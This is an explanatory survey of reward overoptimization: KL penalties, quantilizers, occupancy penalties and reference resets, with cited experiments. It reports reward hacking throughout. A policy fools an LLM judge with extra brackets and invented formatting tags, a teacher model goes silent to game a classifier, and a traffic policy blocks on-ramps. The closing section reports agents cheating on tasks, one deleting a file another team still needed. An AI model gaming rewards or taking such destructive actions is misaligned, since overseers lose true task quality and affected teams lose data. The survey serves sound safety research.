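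To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring texts found one that scored 2.2, but its probability under the Llama model was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced that text 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

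These findings point to light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The scores also combine true reward and error, so light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Light-tailed error that is independent of true reward shouldn't produce the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error is not independent, and that the outputs a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. Even weaker dependence can stop true reward from rising. They give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but makes errors only on outputs of middling quality. The highest-scoring outputs are then almost all middling, however strong the selection.

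They acknowledge other explanations, including heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models. Heavy-tailed error that is independent of true reward could cancel a gain, but it couldn't lower the average true reward of selected outputs below the base policy's, because a better output always has a better chance of passing a threshold. A fall below that level would therefore be evidence that the error depends on true reward.

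### When the base policy is only an imitation

These guarantees are all relative to the base policy. The people whose writing a language model learned from may be trustworthy in some respect, but the base policy is only a prediction of what they would write. Cohen and colleagues showed that a KL limit toward this prediction may not keep an agent close to what the people would do.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because the training data don't rule it out. Training minimizes the divergence of the people from the imitator, which is only 0.01 nats here. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the agent takes the action 1% of the time and they never take it.

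The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of people's behavior and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program that predicts the people well can be modified to behave identically until some unprecedented event and maximize the reward afterward. The data fit both programs equally well, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the modification takes D extra bits, the imitator must give the modified program at least 2⁻ᴰ times the weight of the original.

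After an event that has never happened before, an agent can switch to behavior that earns near-maximal reward and keep its total KL divergence to at most about 0.69·D nats, however long it continues. D is small when the event and the reward are simple to describe. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

A quantilizer based on the same imitator is partly protected. If D = 20, the imitator gives the modified program a weight of about one in a million, and a 0.1-quantilizer raises that to at most one in 100,000. Both a quantilizer and a KL-limited policy can make the behavior certain at a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the imitator, but the quantilizer is much safer below that.

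Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The team couldn't find a fixed KL penalty that worked, so they gave the teacher a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing back, which the classifier scored as neutral. The first few turns used most of the budget, but staying silent after that added little KL.

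GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent under the 10-nat budget and more frequent under the 20-nat budget, so a low KL divergence per token provides little reassurance. The experiment shows that an agent can use a modest budget to lock an imitator into a simple, unhelpful pattern, but not that reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple, which the theorem also requires. Empty replies are also far from catastrophic.

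As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask for help. If the set contains the correct model, a limit on KL divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people themselves. The trained policy then cannot take actions that the people would never take, although it could still often take actions that they rarely take. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large models.

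The weight an ideal imitator gives to short programs also matters for an older objection to quantilizers, which one forum writer put in terms of bits. Among 2ⁿ random draws from the base distribution, one probably ranks in about the top 2⁻ⁿ, and specifying which one takes only n bits. An optimizer with about n bits of choice can therefore match a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. Conversely, if the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy has probability roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so the quantilizer can match the optimizer. The writer concluded that quantilizing is no better than restricting an AI's output, an approach MIRI had already found unsatisfactory.

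However, the equivalence concerns performance. The quantilizer's guarantee about harm comes from choosing at random, which the optimizer doesn't do. The converse also requires a base distribution that favors short programs. A base distribution that closely matched human behavior could give a simple but inhuman strategy a far lower probability.

### How much optimization to allow

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for optimizing a proxy only partially. Under its assumptions, a highly capable agent that fully maximizes a fixed proxy does worse than a policy chosen with no information at all, unless the designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. The paper suggests that this could mean millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent. That figure depends on the assumption that the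 value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, except perhaps within groups of similar outcomes. Reward models rely on broader generalization, so the figure is better read as an illustration than as an estimate.

In a second theorem, Goldilocks' Law, they show that a proxy with very little information can still improve on the uninformed starting point if a KL penalty keeps optimization weak enough. The formula for the ideal policy implies that, as 1/β rises from zero, the true reward at first changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. Any proxy that tends to give better outputs higher scores therefore helps at first. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but it doesn't identify the point at which designers should stop optimizing.

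Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They doubt that limiting the amount of optimization is worth the loss in performance. They expect satisficers and quantilizers to perform significantly worse because such agents restrict all planning and execution, harmful or not. Their judgment is about agents that limit optimization when they act, not about KL penalties during training.

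A quantilizer's cap on the density ratio restricts a brilliant plan as much as an equally rare disaster. If the base policy would propose the plan once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose it at most once in 100,000 times, whereas a policy with a KL limit of 2.3 nats could choose it about 20% of the time. Shah and colleagues reported no measurements of the loss in performance, and they noted that most methods of limited optimization had not yet been tested in frontier systems.

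## Goodhart's law in simulated environments and in current training

In small simulated environments, researchers write the true reward themselves and can calculate the best possible policy, so they can measure both the damage from overoptimization and how much true reward is lost by preventing it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured both across a wide range of randomly generated tasks and found a geometric explanation for why true reward rises and then falls.

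### Why the true reward turns down

The tasks are Markov decision processes, in which an agent is always in one of a set of states. Each action earns a reward and moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action.

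The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. A reward function is a direction in this space. The angle between two reward functions, after removing any part of them that no policy can affect, measures how much they disagree. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite order.

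Optimization that starts inside the polytope moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a face of the polytope, it turns and follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose the two rewards are 60° apart and each has length 1. At first, every unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy reward and cos 60° = 0.5 to the true reward. Then the path meets a face and turns 45° away from the true reward. Each unit now adds 0.71 to the proxy but changes the true reward by cos 105° = −0.26. The proxy is as accurate as before, since its angle to the true reward is still 60°. The true reward falls only because of the limits on what policies can do. Each additional turn bends the path further from the proxy's direction, so a decline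 becomes more likely as optimization continues.

To measure how often optimizing a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues used grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff edge, environments with random transitions and up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimized each proxy at increasing levels of pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real training.

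One of their two ways to control the optimization pressure was a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of the agent's choices. With N available actions, entropy equals log N minus the KL divergence from a uniformly random choice. The bonus is therefore a KL penalty toward a policy that acts at random, and as it was weakened, the true reward could still peak and then fall. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. But we can learn little from it about the value of a good base policy, because a random policy contains no information about what people want.

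### A stopping rule with a guarantee

If designers know that the true reward is at most θ away from the proxy, they can stop before any decline. Suppose the path currently runs at an angle φ to the proxy. In the worst case the true reward is φ + θ away from the path, so it is certain to rise only if φ + θ is less than 90°, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The proxy's own rate of gain reveals cos φ. The rule is to stop as soon as

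(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R‖

where distance is between occupancy measures and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector. Karwowski and colleagues proved that if the rate of gain only ever falls, this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward on the path. (The inequality in their pseudocode appears to be reversed, so that training would continue only while the gain is below the threshold.)

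In the 60° example, the threshold is 0.87. Training continues on the first stretch, where the proxy gains 1 per unit, and stops at the turn, where the gain drops to 0.71. The proxy would also gain 0.71 per unit if the face turned the path 45° toward the true reward. Training would still stop, missing a true gain of 0.97 per unit, because the proxy gain alone doesn't show which way the path has turned.

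In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. If the real angle is larger than θ, the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward, so the guarantee still depends on an independent measurement of what the designers want. Estimating occupancy measures also takes a lot of computation in large environments.

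### Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, with human play as the base distribution:

| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Finishing quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Moving forward without falling | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

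Each quantilizer was a network that imitated only the top fraction q of the demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward. At q = 0.01 in Hopper, that left about 38 demonstrations. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizing agents all earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward. In Hopper, the agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three games but rarely beat plain imitation. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper did substantially better than the imitator, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines, but the maximizing agents were the only baseline it beat in every game.

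The quantilizer's guarantee about hidden harm applied only to Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the reward could never be positive, but quantilization worked best in Hopper. Carey points out that a practical quantilizer learns from a sample of the base distribution and copies that sample imperfectly. No agent in the test had a KL penalty, so we can't tell from it whether quantilization or a KL penalty works better.

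### Penalizing where a policy ends up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares KL penalties with a stricter alternative, chi-squared (χ²) divergence. χ² divergence averages the density ratio itself rather than its logarithm, then subtracts one, so a few enormous ratios make it very large.

They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

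true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The bound follows from splitting the proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average error by more than √χ². Subtracting √(1 − r²) times this maximum from the proxy gain, then dividing by r, gives the bound. If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2, a χ² of 4 guarantees a true gain of at least 1. At a χ² of 16, the bound is −0.5, which no longer rules out a loss.

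The result requires finite variance but not light tails. The 0.15-nat policy in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed example has a χ² of about 100,000, so even a loose limit on χ² excludes it.

A limit on χ² is stricter than a KL limit but looser than a quantilizer's cap. A 0.1-quantilizer has a χ² of 9. Another policy with the same χ² could raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to about 0.3%. The quantilizer could raise it only to 0.001%, while a policy under a KL limit of 2.3 nats could raise it to 20%.

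Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to occupancy measures instead of to the action probabilities in each state. In their simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at every step barely changes the action probabilities but eventually pushes blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities cannot provide a guarantee like theirs. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

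They tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the policy blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. The table shows true reward, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Where an occupancy penalty had two versions, the table shows the better one.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy | Training on true reward |
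|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Every penalty prevented the collapse, including the ordinary KL penalty on actions. But in the pandemic and glucose tasks, the ordinary penalty left the policy about as good as the base policy. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions produced real gains in both tasks, and this mattered more than the choice between KL and χ² divergence. KL did better than χ² in the pandemic task. In RLHF, χ² led by less than the variation between KL runs with different random seeds.

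These results use the best penalty weight for each method, and finding it requires the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues report that χ² and occupancy penalties worked across a wider range of weights, which would help designers who can't measure the true reward. Based on their theory, they also recommend increasing the weight as the correlation weakens. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the objective that uses this weight.

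### Training without a KL penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues expected occupancy penalties to become important once developers trained language models as agents over many turns. Several developers have instead dropped the penalty for diverging from the base policy, mainly for tasks that a program can check. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained without one. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as having removed the penalty, but contradict Lambert by listing Kimi K2 as having kept it. Lambert also helped develop TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. In TMax, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe has none.

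Lambert explains that automatic checks are much harder to exploit than reward models, and that long agent tasks have a different problem. The model being trained drifts from the slightly older copy that generated its training examples, which destabilizes training. In TMax, this instability was absent below five turns and grew beyond ten. Newer algorithms skip tokens on which the model and the older copy disagree too much. This keeps training stable, but it doesn't keep the model near a trusted base, because the older copy moves along with the model.

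Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, cite contrary findings that a well-designed KL penalty improves both reasoning and stability. They also note that the optimal policy can lose its variety without a penalty. When there is a penalty and answers are graded only as right or wrong, the optimal policy keeps the correct answers in the same proportions to one another as in the base policy.

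Their own method makes the penalty stronger on easy prompts, to preserve the range of problems a model can solve in k attempts. At k = 4, the penalty is 250 times the standard strength for a prompt that the ideal policy solves 90% of the time, and about a third of the standard strength for one it solves 10% of the time. This reason for using a KL penalty would hold even if the reward were perfect.

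Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues show how much the source of the reward matters. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math problems, with either a program or a small language model judging its answers. Before training, the Qwen model's accuracy was 37.5%.

| | Program checks answers | Language model judges answers |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
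| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference with the program, but it prevented a collapse with the language model judge. In a similar run with a smaller model, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The team didn't tune the KL weight for these tasks, so a better weight might have narrowed the gap between the KL penalty and gradient regularization.

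Gradient regularization steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward by subtracting a multiple of that reward's squared gradient. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, a 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons when trained with this method, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. The theory that sharp peaks are errors assumes that true quality varies smoothly between similar answers, which is doubtful for math, where one wrong digit can spoil an answer. The method could also favor a broad region of answers that the proxy consistently overrates.

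*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes another alternative to the KL penalty, which adds a bonus to the reward for answers that score well but that the policy rarely gives. The bonus discourages the policy from concentrating on one answer that may be overrated. The method's gold reward peaked at 1.43, against 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, another common training algorithm. A more pessimistic method, which optimizes for the worst plausible reward, reached only 0.79.

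### Moving the reference model

Some developers keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In theory, this is equivalent to weakening the penalty. With reward r and penalty coefficient β, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so k rounds multiply it by exp(kr/β) and rescale. A single round with a coefficient of β/k would have the same optimal policy.

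Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference model and using a smaller β are not equivalent in practice. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06 without. At the point where the theory predicts that the two runs should match, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. In a broader comparison with tuned penalties, resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets also helped two of the three other models tested and made almost no difference to the third. Gradually lowering β without moving the reference model also helped, but less than resets did.

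The team attributes this to the long training between resets, which settles the policy in regions where the proxy reward is flatter and more accurate. Whatever the reason, two procedures with the same ideal policy produced different true rewards. Gao and colleagues had found that gold reward depended only on the distance from the initial policy, whatever the penalty, but here resets gave a higher gold reward than any fixed penalty at a comparable distance.

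Resets also weaken the protection that a fixed base policy provides. Suppose the base policy gives an answer once in a million times, and the proxy scores it one point above everything else. With β = 0.3, one round makes that answer about 28 times more likely, or roughly one in 36,000. After five rounds, the ideal policy gives it about 95% of the time. A fixed penalty of β = 0.06 would have the same effect, but it would stay at 0.06, while each further reset lowers the effective penalty. Average gold reward on ordinary test prompts can improve throughout without revealing a rare and very harmful answer.

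### How often current agents cheat

Outsiders can usually measure how the largest commercial models behave, but not how individual training choices affect that behavior. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

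These figures do not isolate the effect of a KL penalty, because the models tested also differ in their base models, training tasks, graders and safety training. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), places open models from Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers. Those companies make GLM and Kimi, which Lambert lists as trained without the penalty, but the other differences could also explain their poor results. Rates vary widely even within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.
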